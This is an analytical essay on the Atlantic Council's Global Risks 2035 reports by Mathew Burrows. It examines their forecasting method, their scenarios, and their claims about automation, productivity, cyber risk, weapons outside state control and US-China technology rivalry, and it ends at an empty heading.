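# The Atlantic Council's Global Risks 2035 reports and what they said about technology

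## The author, the earlier intelligence forecasts and the scenario method

*Global Risks 2035: The Search for a New Normal* (September 2016) and its update, *Decline or New Renaissance?* (October 2019), are long-range reports on world politics by Mathew Burrows, a former US intelligence analyst. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that works mainly on foreign and security policy, published both. Their main subjects are conflict between states and political and economic strain within them. Burrows treats technology, including automation, artificial intelligence, cyberattack and synthetic biology, as one of several causes, along with ageing populations, scarce water and the rise of China.

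In *Global Risks 2035*, Burrows (2016) gave whoever would win the American presidential election that November a checklist of eleven tasks for the new administration's first hundred days. He put the use of strategic foresight in decision making at the top. Two other tasks concern technology. One is to keep geoengineering, drones, synthetic biology and nanotechnology from becoming threats to national security. The other is to set rules for offensive cyber operations while halting the slide towards a segmented internet.

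Burrows drafted the 2004, 2008 and 2012 editions of Global Trends, the public forecasts that the National Intelligence Council issues every four years or so, looking 15 to 20 years ahead. The Council is the US intelligence community's centre for long-range analysis. He retired from it in 2013 and went on to direct the Atlantic Council's Strategic Foresight Initiative. For the 2016 report, he started from the method and findings of Global Trends, though he stresses that the report is not an official product.

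### Megatrends, game-changers and scenarios

The terms "megatrend" and "game-changer" come from the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012), the last edition Burrows drafted. A megatrend is a factor that "will likely occur under any scenario", while a game-changer is a critical variable whose course is far less certain. In the executive summary, the Council makes the stronger claim that the megatrends are "virtually certain". *Global Trends 2030* named four megatrends: the empowerment of individuals, the diffusion of power among states and from states to networks, demographic change, and growing demand for food, water and energy. It posed its six game-changers as questions about the world economy, governance, conflict, regional instability, technology and the role of the United States. The technology question was whether breakthroughs would come in time to raise productivity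 and relieve the pressures of population growth, urbanisation and climate change.

Scenarios, which the Council also called alternative worlds, are the futures that result when the megatrends continue and the game-changers turn out in different ways. The Council described four in 2012. In Stalled Engines, the United States draws inward, globalisation stalls and the risk of war between states rises. In Fusion, the best case, China and the United States work together and other countries follow. In Gini-Out-of-the-Bottle, named after the standard measure of inequality, some countries do very well while others fail. In Nonstate World, private groups and individuals use new technology to take the lead on global problems. The Council thought none of the four was inevitable and expected the real future to mix elements of them all.

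Burrows kept these categories in 2016 but rearranged them because he thought many of the worse trends had sped up. Part 1 of his report covers domestic strains: frustrated middle classes, ageing, scarcity of food and water, and technology. Part 2 covers the breakdown of the international order, from Russia and the Middle East to China and global governance, and Part 3 presents the futures. The new order reads well, but each of the first two parts mixes megatrends with game-changers, so a reader can no longer tell from a topic's place how sure Burrows is about it.

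The change is clearest in technology. In 2012 the National Intelligence Council listed as a game-changer whether technological breakthroughs would arrive in time. In 2016, in a chapter titled "Technology with downsides", Burrows had "no doubt" that dramatic breakthroughs were coming but was uncertain about their economic and security effects.

### Four assumptions from the 1990s

Burrows attributes much of the distress of the years before 2016 to mistaken expectations. He writes that Western governments and commentators of the 1990s shared four assumptions, all of which "now lie in tatters".

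They expected economic interdependence to lower the risk of war, but Burrows points to Russia's conflict with Ukraine and the disputes in the South China Sea, which continued despite clear gains from peace. They thought ideology was dead, and he cites jihadism, state capitalism and a comeback of authoritarian rule. They expected the liberal order to keep its appeal, even for historic powers such as China and Russia that had stood outside it. Both countries had different ideas, some of which nationalist parties in the West adopted. They also assumed that technological growth would be purely beneficial, a belief Burrows attributes to Silicon Valley in particular. He counters that automation had in the short term destroyed more jobs than it created, that authoritarian governments had learned to watch their citizens through social media, and that biotechnology could prove a "time bomb" if nobody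 attended to it.

Burrows keeps much of the first of these four beliefs. Later in the report he dismisses as far-fetched any war between major powers over energy, water or Arctic routes, arguing that interdependent countries would lose far more than they could win, which is more or less the 1990s argument. The fourth is easy to refute because it includes the word "purely", so one serious harm disproves it. The National Intelligence Council had not believed it in 2012 either, when it warned that small groups would gain access to cyber tools, precision weapons and bioterror weapons. In 2016 Burrows mostly changed how much weight he gave to existing warnings.

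### What went into the 2016 report

The method relies mostly on expert judgement, some of it openly personal. Burrows introduces his view of which technologies will matter most by 2035 (information technology, automation and manufacturing) with the words "My hunch is".

The report's numbers come largely from International Futures, a computer model of long-run economic, population and political change at the University of Denver's Pardee Center. The Atlantic Council had used it with the Zurich Insurance Group to study cyber risk and demographic change, and Burrows draws on both studies. Researchers project a base case, change one assumption and compare the results. In the base case, China's annual shortfall in pension spending grows from $175 billion to nearly $1.4 trillion by 2035. A sustained inflow of migrants to Germany could add more than $350 billion to its GDP by 2035 relative to the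 base case, if the newcomers become as productive as the average German worker. Another run assumes cures for cancer, heart disease and diabetes, which raise the consumption needs of French retirees relative to GDP by more than 14 percent. Each result is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. The modelling does not cover the five futures at the end of the report, which Burrows describes in prose.

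Burrows also drew on fiction. He credits an "Art of the Future" project to the National Intelligence Council, though the collection he quotes, *War Stories from the Future*, is an Atlantic Council publication. His chapter on weapons includes a summary of one of its stories, "From a Remove" by Alec Meden. In the story, a few million people have claimed second citizenship of a nation that exists only on the internet. Its military arm, Scalpel, disables a country's nuclear missiles by flying commercial drones packed with explosives into the silos as they open. The story illustrates how a cheap tool might beat an expensive one. It is not evidence that this will happen, and Burrows labels it a "fictional interlude", but the forecasts around it don't give probabilities either.

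The least expected contributor was the Primakov Institute of World Economy and International Relations in Moscow, which had decades of experience in long-range forecasting. It worked with the Atlantic Council on a joint study, *Global System on the Brink* (Burrows, Manning and colleagues, 2016). Burrows and the institute's director, Alexander Dynkin, explained in the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *5 Questions* (2015) that they had first meant only to update their separate outlooks for 2030, but then the Ukraine crisis began and they saw their two countries on a collision course. Carnegie partly funded the study.

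The 2016 report draws heavily on this study. Its chapter on war between major powers repeats whole passages nearly word for word, including the comparison with the later Cold War, when each side knew which zones were off limits, and the account of how fighting in Ukraine could draw in NATO and end with Russian nuclear use. The footnote to an opening sentence on the spread of international conflict cites a newspaper article about robots in Chinese factories, evidently by mistake. This chapter, the darkest in a paper written for an American president, therefore relies on work with Russian co-authors. That counts in its favour as a check against a purely Washington view, though a reader could easily miss the Russian contribution.

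### The five futures

Burrows ends with three main scenarios and two social trends that would affect any of them. In its press release, the Atlantic Council listed all five as "Alternative Worlds", without distinguishing the scenarios from the trends.

Fragmented World is the base case. Globalisation slows but continues, and protectionists grow stronger but win outright only on immigration. The big Pacific and Atlantic trade agreements fail or shrink, Britain gets a soft exit from the European Union with access to the single market, and Iraq and Syria remain failing states. Rival powers still cooperate on some issues, such as climate change, and Russia and China may even relax a little as the West turns inward. According to the Atlantic Council's *Wanted* (2016), an account of the launch, Burrows called this scenario "not a very nice world", but one that avoids some of the biggest risks.

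In New Cold War, that world splits into two camps, with China, Russia and their partners opposing the United States, Europe, Japan and other allies. Both sides wage economic war, and cyberspace becomes a key battleground where states and terrorists sabotage infrastructure. A limited clash could grow into a full conventional or nuclear war. Burrows gives more than one possible cause. In the report, the United States might start the conflict by putting high tariffs on Chinese goods, breaking with its NATO and European partners and quarrelling with its neighbours over immigration. In the press release, China implodes and turns to nationalism, and the threat unites the West. A government would prepare differently for a divided Western alliance than for a united one.

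Strange Bedfellows is the scenario that technology drives. The argument runs as follows.

1. The cost and skill needed to use cyber and biological weapons fall, until groups without a state behind them can do damage that once took a government.
2. Terrorists, who in 2016 aimed mainly at mass casualties, see how much disruption the new tools allow and turn to disabling critical infrastructure.
3. The main line of conflict then runs between states and nonstate actors, and no longer between one state and another.
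4. Every government now wants the dangerous technology under its own control, and state-run laboratories end up with a monopoly on biological or cyber work.
5. Security displaces economic growth as the overriding aim of all regimes, a condition Burrows calls close to Hobbesian, after the philosopher who held that people accept a strong state out of fear.
6. Rivals such as the United States and China go on distrusting each other but cooperate against the common enemy, and this softens their other quarrels.

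The early steps extend developments Burrows could already point to in 2016. He gives some support for the fourth step, since he thinks a high-profile bioterrorist attack could push research into government-controlled settings, which would slow discovery in harmless fields. But he does not explain how a state would regain a monopoly on tools that amateurs already own, and he writes elsewhere that the new knowledge "cannot be reversed".

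The last step is less convincing. Burrows himself says that criminal groups might sell their cyber services to states, and a government that can hire such a group has less reason to help a rival destroy it. He also says, in his chapter on arms control, that new controls on biological weapons would be possible only if the major powers were already cooperating, but in Strange Bedfellows the danger has to produce that cooperation. A large enough shock might bring it about, which seems to be Burrows's idea, though he doesn't say so.

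The scenario also reverses the Nonstate World scenario of 2012, in which technology let private actors take the lead in confronting global problems. In the newer scenario, written four years later, private actors have become the problem and the state returns to deal with them.

Ageless World, one of two trends that could modify the main scenarios, assumes life expectancy of about ninety in rich countries by 2035. People work for fifty years instead of thirty or thirty-five, some with medical enhancements that sharpen their minds, and wealth accumulates among the old. Burrows expects such societies to be conservative and inward-looking, which makes Fragmented World more likely, and less willing to fight, which makes New Cold War less likely. In Urban Oasis, the other trend, large cities maintain trade, migration and technical cooperation among themselves when national governments fall out,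 on the model of the Hanseatic League, the medieval alliance of trading towns. The cities could slow a slide into conflict but might not stop it.

### Forecasts without odds

Before the 2012 edition, the National Intelligence Council commissioned a review of the previous four from Steve Weber, a professor at Berkeley, and Eli Ratner, then an analyst at the research organisation RAND. Burrows summarised their verdict as "very positive". He reported that they praised the choice of drivers and the regional analysis, and that their main criticism was that the forecasts kept underestimating the rate of change. The 2008 edition, for example, forecast a multipolar world by 2025, but Burrows thought it had arrived in the 2010s.

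The National Intelligence Council published a longer list of reviewers' complaints. Besides speed, the reviewers wanted more on the American role, relations between states and nonstate actors, crises and sudden breaks, ideology, and second- and third-order consequences. They granted that the series had the directions right, "China up, Russia down", though that judgment looks less secure after 2014. Burrows concedes that the 2008 edition expected Russia to stay mired in its internal problems, and did not expect it to annex Crimea or return to the Middle East as an active power. Even a correct forecast of Russia's decline was a poor guide to what it would do, because a country can decline economically and still become more dangerous.

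Two outside critics, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' political predictions against events, went further in a September 2012 *Foreign Policy* article on the series. In the extract in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), they note that most experts barely beat chance when predicting five years ahead, and they doubt that anyone can do much better than chance at 15 to 20 years. They still ask for "more explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities". One of their examples, the 1997 edition's forecast that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, could be tested when that year came, but another, multipolarity by 2025, is so generic that almost any outcome might seem to confirm it.

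They also accused the series of "treating the conventional wisdom of the present as the blueprint" for the future, in a line quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030*. Burrows's changes in outlook give this some support. He was hopeful in 2012, a year after the Arab Spring, and gloomy in 2016, after Crimea, the Islamic State and the Brexit vote, and he describes his base case as a straight line from the present. He can reply that the 2004 edition had a scenario about a new caliphate and that the 2008 edition did not rule out a return to nineteenth-century arms races and territorial expansion. This is a fair defense of the series' imagination but weaker evidence of its accuracy, since a forecaster who describes enough possible worlds will usually have described something like the real one.

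Scenarios can be defended as aids to planning rather than predictions. The Council called prediction "an impossible feat" and offered a framework for thinking, so that governments could prevent bad futures and bring about good ones. If a warning leads governments to prevent an event, it would be wrong to count the warning as a miss. It is also hard to assign odds to the scenarios, because odds require distinct outcomes and the Council expected the real future to blend all of them. Horowitz and Tetlock themselves, quoted on the blog Giddy Minds (2012), saw value in the exercise even if it barely improved knowledge of the future, because it brings analysts together with outsiders and makes policymakers look beyond the day's business.

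This defence fits the scenarios better than the rest of the report, where Burrows repeatedly makes predictions. He ranks the regions where a war might turn nuclear, with South Asia first. He writes that terrorists would "undoubtedly" obtain a nuclear device by 2035 if Russia and the United States stop cooperating on nuclear security amid growing hostility. Elsewhere he says that a war between great powers "cannot be ruled out", a claim that no event could contradict. Policymakers have asked for firmer forecasts. *Geopolitical Forecasting* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) cites Henry Kissinger, who in 1973 wanted "estimates of the relevant betting odds".

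Burrows could have kept his scenarios and attached odds to the checkable events in them. Fragmented World had at least two such events. It had the United States abandoning the Pacific trade agreement, which happened in January 2017, and Britain keeping its access to the single market, which did not happen. Two outcomes prove little, but with a few dozen such forecasts, each given a percentage, readers could have checked within five years whether the events he called "likely" tended to happen.

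Burrows's decision to leave out an optimistic future has the same problem. The 2012 edition had one, called Fusion. So did the joint study with the Primakov Institute, published only months before the September report. In its scenario, A New Global Concert, the threat of nuclear war in the Middle East and South Asia drives the great powers to cooperate. Burrows says he would have liked to write such a scenario for the September report, but "the chances appear slim in the next two decades", and he judged his three main scenarios the most appropriate for planning. He gives no number for this probability, and he doesn't apply the same test to Strange Bedfellows, which he includes because it is "worth thinking about". An unlikely good outcome can also be worth thinking about, as his chapter on the Middle East shows. His base case there is an almost endless cycle of violence, yet he also wrote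 a hopeful scenario and used it to work out that peace would need pressure from the outside powers and a forum open to both Sunni and Shia states, modelled on the 1975 Helsinki Accord between the Cold War blocs.

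## The 2016 report on jobs, the internet and weapons

### From automation to a backlash

In the 2016 report, Burrows links factory robots to the weakening of the world order. In his account, automation, robotics and artificial intelligence push skilled and unskilled people out of their jobs faster than they can learn new ones. The owners of new firms and a few highly skilled employees collect most of the gains, so inequality grows. Those who lose out turn against both globalisation and technology and vote for politicians who distrust international institutions, so governments cooperate less.

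Burrows spreads this argument across several chapters and supports it unevenly. He backs the claim that workers will be displaced faster than they can be retrained with one footnote, to *Race Against the Machine*, a 2012 book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT. He writes that digital technologies have produced fewer jobs than the motor industry did earlier in the twentieth century, but he doesn't say how many jobs machines have taken or how long retraining takes.

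Burrows has better evidence on inequality. He reprints a chart by the economist Branko Milanovic showing how real incomes changed around the world between 1988 and 2008. Incomes rose by up to 60 percent at the very top, and by about 3 percent a year in the middle third. People somewhat below the top 5 percent, mostly the American and European middle classes, gained little or nothing. He also notes that the share of Americans in the labour force fell from around 67 percent before the 2008 financial crisis to 62 or 63 percent afterwards. Much of the drop came from unskilled men in their forties and early fifties.

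These figures show who lost ground but not why. Competition from Asian factories could produce much the same pattern as automation, and Burrows blames both. *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (Gordon, 2014) stresses trade, citing research that roughly half of the seven million manufacturing jobs America lost between 2000 and 2011 had gone before 2008, when Chinese imports were surging. *Our World Transformed* (Burrows, Bohl and Moyer, 2017), a follow-up study, observed that many voters blamed trade agreements for the loss of middle-class jobs, though the newspaper article cited in its footnote is headlined "Most US Manufacturing Jobs Lost to Technology, Not Trade".

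If that headline is right, many voters have blamed the wrong cause. That would explain how automation could produce a revolt against trade, since a government can put a tariff on Chinese steel more easily than it can tax robots. Burrows doesn't make this argument in 2016. He says only that earlier technological revolutions also provoked a backlash, and gives no source. One of his examples fits poorly, because older Britons were more likely to vote for Brexit and many of them had already retired, so they had no job to lose to automation.

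Public anger could plausibly weaken cooperation, and the 2017 study estimated what effects that might have. Burrows and colleagues used the International Futures model to compare a world in which trade rebounds with one in which protectionists win. In the protectionist scenario, the world produces $44 trillion less in total by 2035, and violent domestic conflict is more probable in sixty-three countries than in the base case. The comparison does not test whether robots would cause such a backlash.

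In his chapter on ageing, Burrows says robots and artificial intelligence could also help make up for the coming decline in the number of workers in rich countries. He cites an estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, that GDP growth would fall by 40 percent even if productivity kept rising at its rapid pace of the past fifty years. Chinese factory owners, short of workers and facing demands for higher pay, were already buying these machines. He worries that spending on pensions and healthcare will leave too little for education and research, and that high-tech industries will then lack skilled people.

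A country can have too few workers and still have many who lost their jobs to machines, because a redundant machinist can't simply become a nurse. Whether automation does more harm or good depends on how many people it displaces, how many vacancies it fills and how quickly displaced workers can move into other jobs. Burrows gives no numbers for any of these, and he doesn't connect the two chapters.

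### Gordon and the optimists

Weak productivity growth also counts against the jobs argument. If machines were replacing people on a large scale, the remaining workers should be producing much more per hour, but Burrows reports few productivity gains in the West since 2008. He recognizes this problem and writes that displacement will continue "even if productivity finally kick starts".

Burrows presents Gordon as the leader of the economists who think the best days are over. In their view, none of the twelve disruptive technologies on a well-known McKinsey list can raise productivity the way electricity, sanitation and motor vehicles did. Burrows gives two growth rates for American productivity, 1.59 percent a year over the past forty years and 2.39 percent over the past eighty. After 20 years, an hour of work yields about 37 percent more at the lower rate and about 60 percent more at the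 higher one.

Burrows misdates the faster rate, however. Gordon calculates that productivity grew by 2.36 percent a year from 1891 to 1972 and by 1.59 percent a year from 1972 to 2013. The 2016 report applies the faster rate to the eighty years up to the present, which include the forty slow years. For that to be true, productivity would have had to grow by about 3.2 percent a year in the first forty years, and growth would since have halved, rather than fallen by a third as it did on Gordon's figures.

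Gordon argues that the inventions of the late nineteenth century changed many parts of life at the same time, and that some of these changes could happen only once. Between 1890 and 1930, almost every home in urban America gained electricity, gas, a telephone, running water and a sewer connection, which left few urban homes to connect. The internet lifted productivity growth to 2.54 percent a year from 1996 to 2004, but growth fell to 1.33 percent a year in the nine years to 2013, despite smartphones and big data.

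Gordon expects the disposable income of the bottom 99 percent of Americans to grow by 0.2 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent for average output per person between 1891 and 2007. He attributes 0.6 points of that fall to the slowdown in innovation since 1972 and the other 1.2 points to ageing, stagnating education, inequality and public debt. Burrows leaves these four causes out of his summary, although he worries about ageing, inequality and debt elsewhere in the report and could have cited Gordon in support.

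*Robert Gordon's Cassandra World* (2014), a reply from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, argues that Gordon's paper has little to do with growth and is mostly about taxes, transfers and inequality. That is a fair criticism of the 0.2 percent figure, but it doesn't address the slowdown in output per hour.

Burrows contrasts Gordon with optimists, including Bill Gates, who argue that firms take time to absorb an invention, so the effects of robotics, advanced automation and artificial intelligence have yet to appear in the statistics. Gordon accepts that such lags exist. Airports, for example, installed electronic check-in kiosks, a product of late-1990s technology, only between 2001 and 2004, but that lag lasted a few years and the gain soon faded. Burrows adds that law and public opinion can also cause delays. He thought engineers had already perfected the technologies in self-driving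 cars, but that scepticism and legal obstacles were holding the cars back.

He asks readers to wait "at least five to seven years" before giving up on the optimists. The words "at least" make this hard to test, because the optimists can answer any disappointing figure by asking for more time. Gordon makes a specific forecast of 1.3 percent annual growth in output per hour over 25 to 40 years. He also argues that innovation can be predicted, and points to five occasions between 1863 and 1949 when people correctly described many of the main inventions of the next 50 to 100 years. Five successes picked out afterwards are little evidence of how many similar forecasts failed, though a forecaster like Burrows might find them encouraging.

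Burrows doesn't choose between the two sides, but he explains why the answer matters. With fewer workers, rich countries can grow only if each one produces more, and a long slowdown would hurt middle classes whose wages have already stagnated for decades. Developing countries can grow more easily because they can still catch up by copying Western business practices.

### The price of an insecure internet

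Burrows sees the lack of a safe internet as the biggest risk to all the new technologies. His figures come from *Overcome by cyber risks?* (2015), a study by the Atlantic Council and Zurich Insurance Group that the Council's Jason Healey led with Barry Hughes, who created the International Futures model. They counted three benefits of being connected: the output of technology firms, higher productivity in the rest of the economy, and the value consumers get from cheaper and better devices. They weighed these against spending on security, the damage from attacks and failures, and the gains people forgo by staying offline. They added up the results from 2010 to 2030 for a base case and four other futures.

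| Future | What happens | Net gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Shangri-La | Defence becomes easier than attack, and new technologies deliver | $190 trillion |
| Base case | Current trends continue | $160 trillion |
| Independent Internet | Private companies keep inventing their way around government control | Close to the base case |
| Leviathan Internet | Governments put strong national borders on the internet | About $140 trillion |
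| Clockwork Orange Internet | Attackers overwhelm every defence | About $70 trillion |

The last two amounts are the base case minus the study's estimated losses of $20 trillion and nearly $90 trillion. World output over the whole period is about $2,000 trillion.

Burrows describes these results inconsistently. In chapter 8 he writes that the cost could reach $90 trillion in the worst cases, "in which cyber crime proliferates or strong national borders fragment the Internet". In chapter 9 he calls the economic effect of national borders modest, and says this was a surprise. The second statement matches the study, in which borders cost about 1 percent of world output over the period and the $90 trillion comes from attacks alone. His plea to stop the slide towards a segmented internet therefore needs grounds other than economic cost. The Leviathan future provides some, because in it information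 technology serves governments that watch their citizens better than it serves the citizens.

He also repeats the study's claim that in rich countries the costs of connection have begun to exceed the benefits. The Atlantic Council reported that Healey told journalists the United States was spending more on cybersecurity each year than it got back. The claim depends on an unusual comparison between a year's costs and only the benefits added that year, which the study illustrates with an imaginary dry cleaner's. In its third year with a computer, the shop pays $4,500 to repair the damage from a hack. New software adds $3,000 to its profits that year, so costs seem to exceed benefits. But the computer and the earlier software still bring in another $6,000, which leaves the shop $4,500 ahead.

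The 2016 report changes the meaning of another figure. Burrows gives $1.2 trillion as the cost of cybersecurity in 2030, but in the study that sum is the damage from attacks and failures. The study lists spending on security separately, at nearly $500 billion. A government that confused the two might conclude that it was already spending enough on security.

The estimates are rough. Atlantic Council and Zurich Insurance Group admit that cost data are scarce and "not very confidence-inspiring". One of their sources puts the cost of cybercrime at 0.02 percent of GDP in Japan and 1.6 percent in Germany. This eightyfold difference between two rich industrial countries probably reflects differences in measurement more than differences in crime. *ICT/Cyber benefits and costs* (Hughes, Bohl and colleagues, 2016) later presented the work in a journal, but better modelling can't make up for the missing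 data behind the estimates.

In the 2016 report, Burrows fears that worries about hacking will keep people from adopting new technology, and he cites a survey in which consumers named hacking worries as the most serious barrier to buying smart-home devices. The study's team had also expected such fears to be expensive, but found that the benefits people forgo are typically worth less than 0.1 percent of GDP, because most buyers trust that the security will work. The study's base case assumes that the wave of information technology will have largely played out in richer countries by 2030. This assumption is closer to Gordon's view of productivity than to Gates's, and a new wave of automation would change the results.

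### Weapons outside state control

Burrows expects three kinds of weapon to spread beyond governments in the next fifteen to twenty years. One is precision weapons, whose main components are already on sale. A group can buy satellite images to find a target and use GPS, which is open to almost everyone, to hit it. He gives the example of Hamas or Hezbollah with highly accurate missiles, which would threaten power stations and other infrastructure as well as American forces stationed abroad. Neighbouring countries might refuse to help fight a group that could strike back at them so accurately. He also warns that accuracy may make attackers overconfident and more willing to strike, because they believe they can limit the damage.

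Cyber tools are cheap, and they let an attacker strike without warning and stay anonymous. In Burrows's worst case, electricity, cash machines, traffic lights, broadcasting and air-traffic software all fail at once for weeks. He says the tools of criminals and lone hackers are still crude compared with those of states, but expects the gap to narrow. He is less consistent about what this means for war. In chapter 4 he writes that cyber is already transforming the nature of conflict, while in chapter 5 he plays down claims that it will change warfare completely and says the main threat is surprise and disruption.

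Synthetic biology's tools for reading, writing and assembling DNA are becoming available to people without specialist training. An amateur could design a genetic sequence on a computer and send it to a printer elsewhere. Burrows notes that James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, included gene editing in his 2016 list of threats from weapons of mass destruction. Burrows also cites 2011 experiments in which American and Dutch scientists tried to create a deadly influenza that could spread between mammals.

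Burrows takes those experiments as a sign of how easily others could make a dangerous virus. But trained scientists ran them in controlled laboratories, so they are weak evidence about what amateurs could do. Someone who has a sequence still has to grow the virus, keep it alive and spread it, and Burrows doesn't discuss how hard that is. He says bioterrorism is "no longer a rare incident or remote possibility" but gives no example of an attack. The trend he describes is real enough to worry about, but he treats access to the tools as if it were the ability to use them. The Strange Bedfellows scenario depends on the same assumption.

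Burrows also writes that non-nuclear missiles with longer ranges and shorter response times, together with highly automated command systems, raise the risk of accidental clashes and rapid escalation between the major powers. He doesn't explain how. Presumably a commander with minutes instead of hours can't find out whether a collision at sea or a strange radar signal is the start of an attack, and an automated system passes the alarm along before anyone has checked it. He thought the Black Sea, where Russian and NATO forces were operating close to each other, was a likely place for such an incident.

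### What he wanted governments to do

Besides the two tasks on emerging technologies and the internet, the hundred-day checklist for the new administration includes bolstering technical training and vocational education, and easing barriers to the immigration of highly skilled workers. These measures are small compared with the problem Burrows describes. If machines displace people faster than they can retrain, more courses will help only if they also retrain people faster. Nothing on the list deals with the concentration of gains among a few owners, and another item, entitlement reform, could reduce the support that displaced workers rely on.

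In chapter 8, on international rules, he names four technologies that "cry out for regulation": geoengineering, drones, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. The same four are on the checklist. He takes them from an article by Stewart Patrick, a scholar of global governance at the Council on Foreign Relations, and gives specific reasons for only two. Geoengineering could disturb the global climate, and synthetic biology makes it easier for amateurs and terrorists to cause harm.

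Such rules need governments that trust one another, or at least some way to detect cheating. Burrows points out that the 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no verification system. If his forecast about jobs is right, agreement will be even harder to reach, because voters angered by automation are the least willing to give power to international bodies. He calls on Western leaders to resist the public mood but says little about how they would win elections while doing so.

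Artificial intelligence is not among the four technologies. The term appears five times in the report, always in connection with jobs, productivity or an ageing workforce. Burrows does not discuss weapons that choose their own targets or people losing control of an AI system, and the sentence on automated command is the closest he comes to military AI. The report portrays an algorithm as a security problem most fully in one of its short stories, "Fingers on the Scale" by Mike Matson. In the story, an economist builds a system that uses data on people's online behaviour to show parents how to improve their children's prospects, and sells it to wealthy families in China, Russia and the Gulf. The CIA then asks him to tamper with the formula so that other countries' elites turn out a little worse.

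## The 2019 update and the technology rivalry between the United States and China

### Whether China could innovate without reform

In chapter 7 of the 2016 report, Burrows treated Chinese technology mainly as an economic problem. China had grown by moving cheap young workers from the countryside into coastal factories. That supply was shrinking, and he expected the population to start ageing quickly by the mid-2020s. Each worker would have to produce more, so China had to make advanced goods instead of cheap ones. The Communist Party had promised Western living standards by 2049, the centenary of its rule. Burrows thought growth of 6 to 7 percent a year would probably achieve this, but he wondered whether an ageing China could manage even 5 percent.

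Burrows saw reasons to doubt that China would soon catch up with the United States in technology. A technology base usually takes decades to build, and the United States needed most of the nineteenth century to catch up with Britain. President Xi Jinping wanted high technology while suppressing dissent, whereas Western science had thrived where people could think freely. Critics added that Chinese schools taught children to memorise rather than to create. But China was spending more and more on research. Western scientists consulted in 2012 for *Global Trends 2030* expected it to lead in a number of fields, though not overall by 2035, and Burrows wrote in 2016 that many experts still agreed.

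Burrows also wrote that China's success or failure in becoming innovative without political reform would be "conclusive proof" of whether prosperity depends on liberal values. One country's experience can't settle that, because China might fail for reasons unrelated to free thought, such as its ageing population. Burrows doesn't define an innovative society, so if China led in some fields and trailed in others, as the scientists expected, both sides could claim to be right.

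The chapter links technology to war through the Party's standing at home. Burrows expected Chinese leaders to seek respect abroad if living standards stopped rising as promised. He cited earlier rivalries, such as the one between Britain and Germany before 1914, in which a power turned aggressive because it feared decline. American companies already worried that Chinese hackers were taking their designs, and security officials disliked Chinese firms buying Western ones for their know-how. In a 2015 Pew survey that he reprinted, 54 percent of Chinese respondents thought the United States was trying to stop China from becoming as powerful, and 28 percent thought it accepted China's rise. He did not mention artificial intelligence in the chapter.

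### Artificial intelligence as a contest between states

By 2019, AI had become a leading example of the rivalry. Burrows (2019) wrote in *Global risks 2035 update* that the American lead in innovation had "appeared assured" five years earlier. Now many experts thought China was ahead in certain areas, such as facial recognition, and had an advantage in the large stores of data needed to perfect AI algorithms. Some American experts thought the close ties between China's civilian research and its military would also let it exploit dual-use technologies, such as AI and robotics, faster. Many Chinese, however, thought the United States' built-in strengths meant China would need decades to catch up. Burrows thought it was too soon to say which country would win.

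He doesn't name any of these experts. The two views don't really conflict, because a country can be decades behind in technology as a whole and still put a particular invention into military service quickly. It is striking that the Chinese thought China was far behind, while Americans worried about its advantages.

Facial recognition is a poor guide to the 2016 question about innovation and freedom, because political control may help this field even if it holds back others. A government that films its citizens has a use for the technology and plenty of pictures to train it on. Burrows says that AI gives the Chinese regime better ways to track dissent, but adds that revolutions have succeeded against the odds before. In 2019 he thought a revolt unlikely but believed that a long slowdown and growing inequality could change that, especially with too few well-paid jobs for new graduates.

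### Separate standards, separate trade

Burrows's larger worry was that governments would protect their technology sectors and so divide the world economy. Experts already feared that the United States, the European Union and China would adopt separate standards for 5G, the newest mobile networks, and that other countries would have to choose among them. China used its Great Firewall to control what its citizens could reach online, and Europe was setting privacy rules that the United States did not adopt. Burrows now considered a broken-up internet "increasingly likely". Trade was also becoming more regional, and conflicting technical standards would separate the regions further. If scientists and engineers also came to work mainly for their own countries, governments would treat technology as a means to military and economic advantage, and something like the Cold War could return.

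Burrows's new argument, which is about trust, is a better reason to fear a divided internet than the one he gave in 2016, when his own modelling showed only a modest economic loss from national borders online. That model did not measure trust. But he doesn't distinguish between quite different kinds of division. A company can obey one set of privacy rules in Paris and another in Chicago, while the Great Firewall can shut it out of China altogether. He also doesn't say how much of either would raise the risk of war.

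He called the outcome an open question because two forces were working in the opposite direction. Multinational businesses, Chinese as well as Western, still wanted to sell everywhere. Research also remained highly international, with the best Chinese scientists training in the United States and international teams developing the most important patents. Governments can weaken both forces by blocking investments and refusing visas, and in one of his scenarios the United States does both.

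### The 375 million workers

The web edition of the update has little on jobs beyond a short recap of the 2016 argument and a caption that reads "Globally, up to 375 million workers may need to switch occupational categories". The text around the caption is about research and multinational firms and does not explain the number.

The figure comes from *Jobs lost, jobs gained*, McKinsey's late 2017 study of the years to 2030, and is the top of a wide range. McKinsey estimated that machines could take over anywhere from almost none to 30 percent of the hours people work worldwide, depending on how fast employers adopt them. The speed of adoption depends in turn on wages, the cost of the machines, regulation and public acceptance. In the fastest case, automation displaces 800 million people, and 375 million of them have to learn new skills and move to a different kind of occupation. At the midpoint,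 where machines take over 15 percent of the hours, it displaces 400 million people, and 75 million have to change occupation. In a slower case, fewer than 10 million have to change.

McKinsey also expected rising incomes, ageing populations and new investment to create jobs, so even the highest figure is not a forecast of unemployment. In nearly all its scenarios, the six countries it studied were at or near full employment by 2030. If displaced workers found new work within a year, wages grew faster than in the baseline model, but if some took years, unemployment rose for a time and average wages in 2030 were lower. Burrows had raised this retraining problem in 2016 without numbers, and these results would have supported his point better than the caption.

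According to the national estimates, rapid automation would require up to 100 million Chinese workers, or 12 percent of the workforce, to change occupation, compared with up to a third of workers in the United States and Germany and nearly half in Japan. If these estimates are right, the political strain Burrows feared from automation would fall more heavily on America and its allies than on China, a point he doesn't make. But the highest estimates may have been too high. In a July 2024 note, McKinsey estimated that up to 12 million people in Europe and the United States combined would need to change jobs. The two studies are not strictly comparable, but a third of the American workforce alone would be more than 50 million people.

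### Three new scenarios

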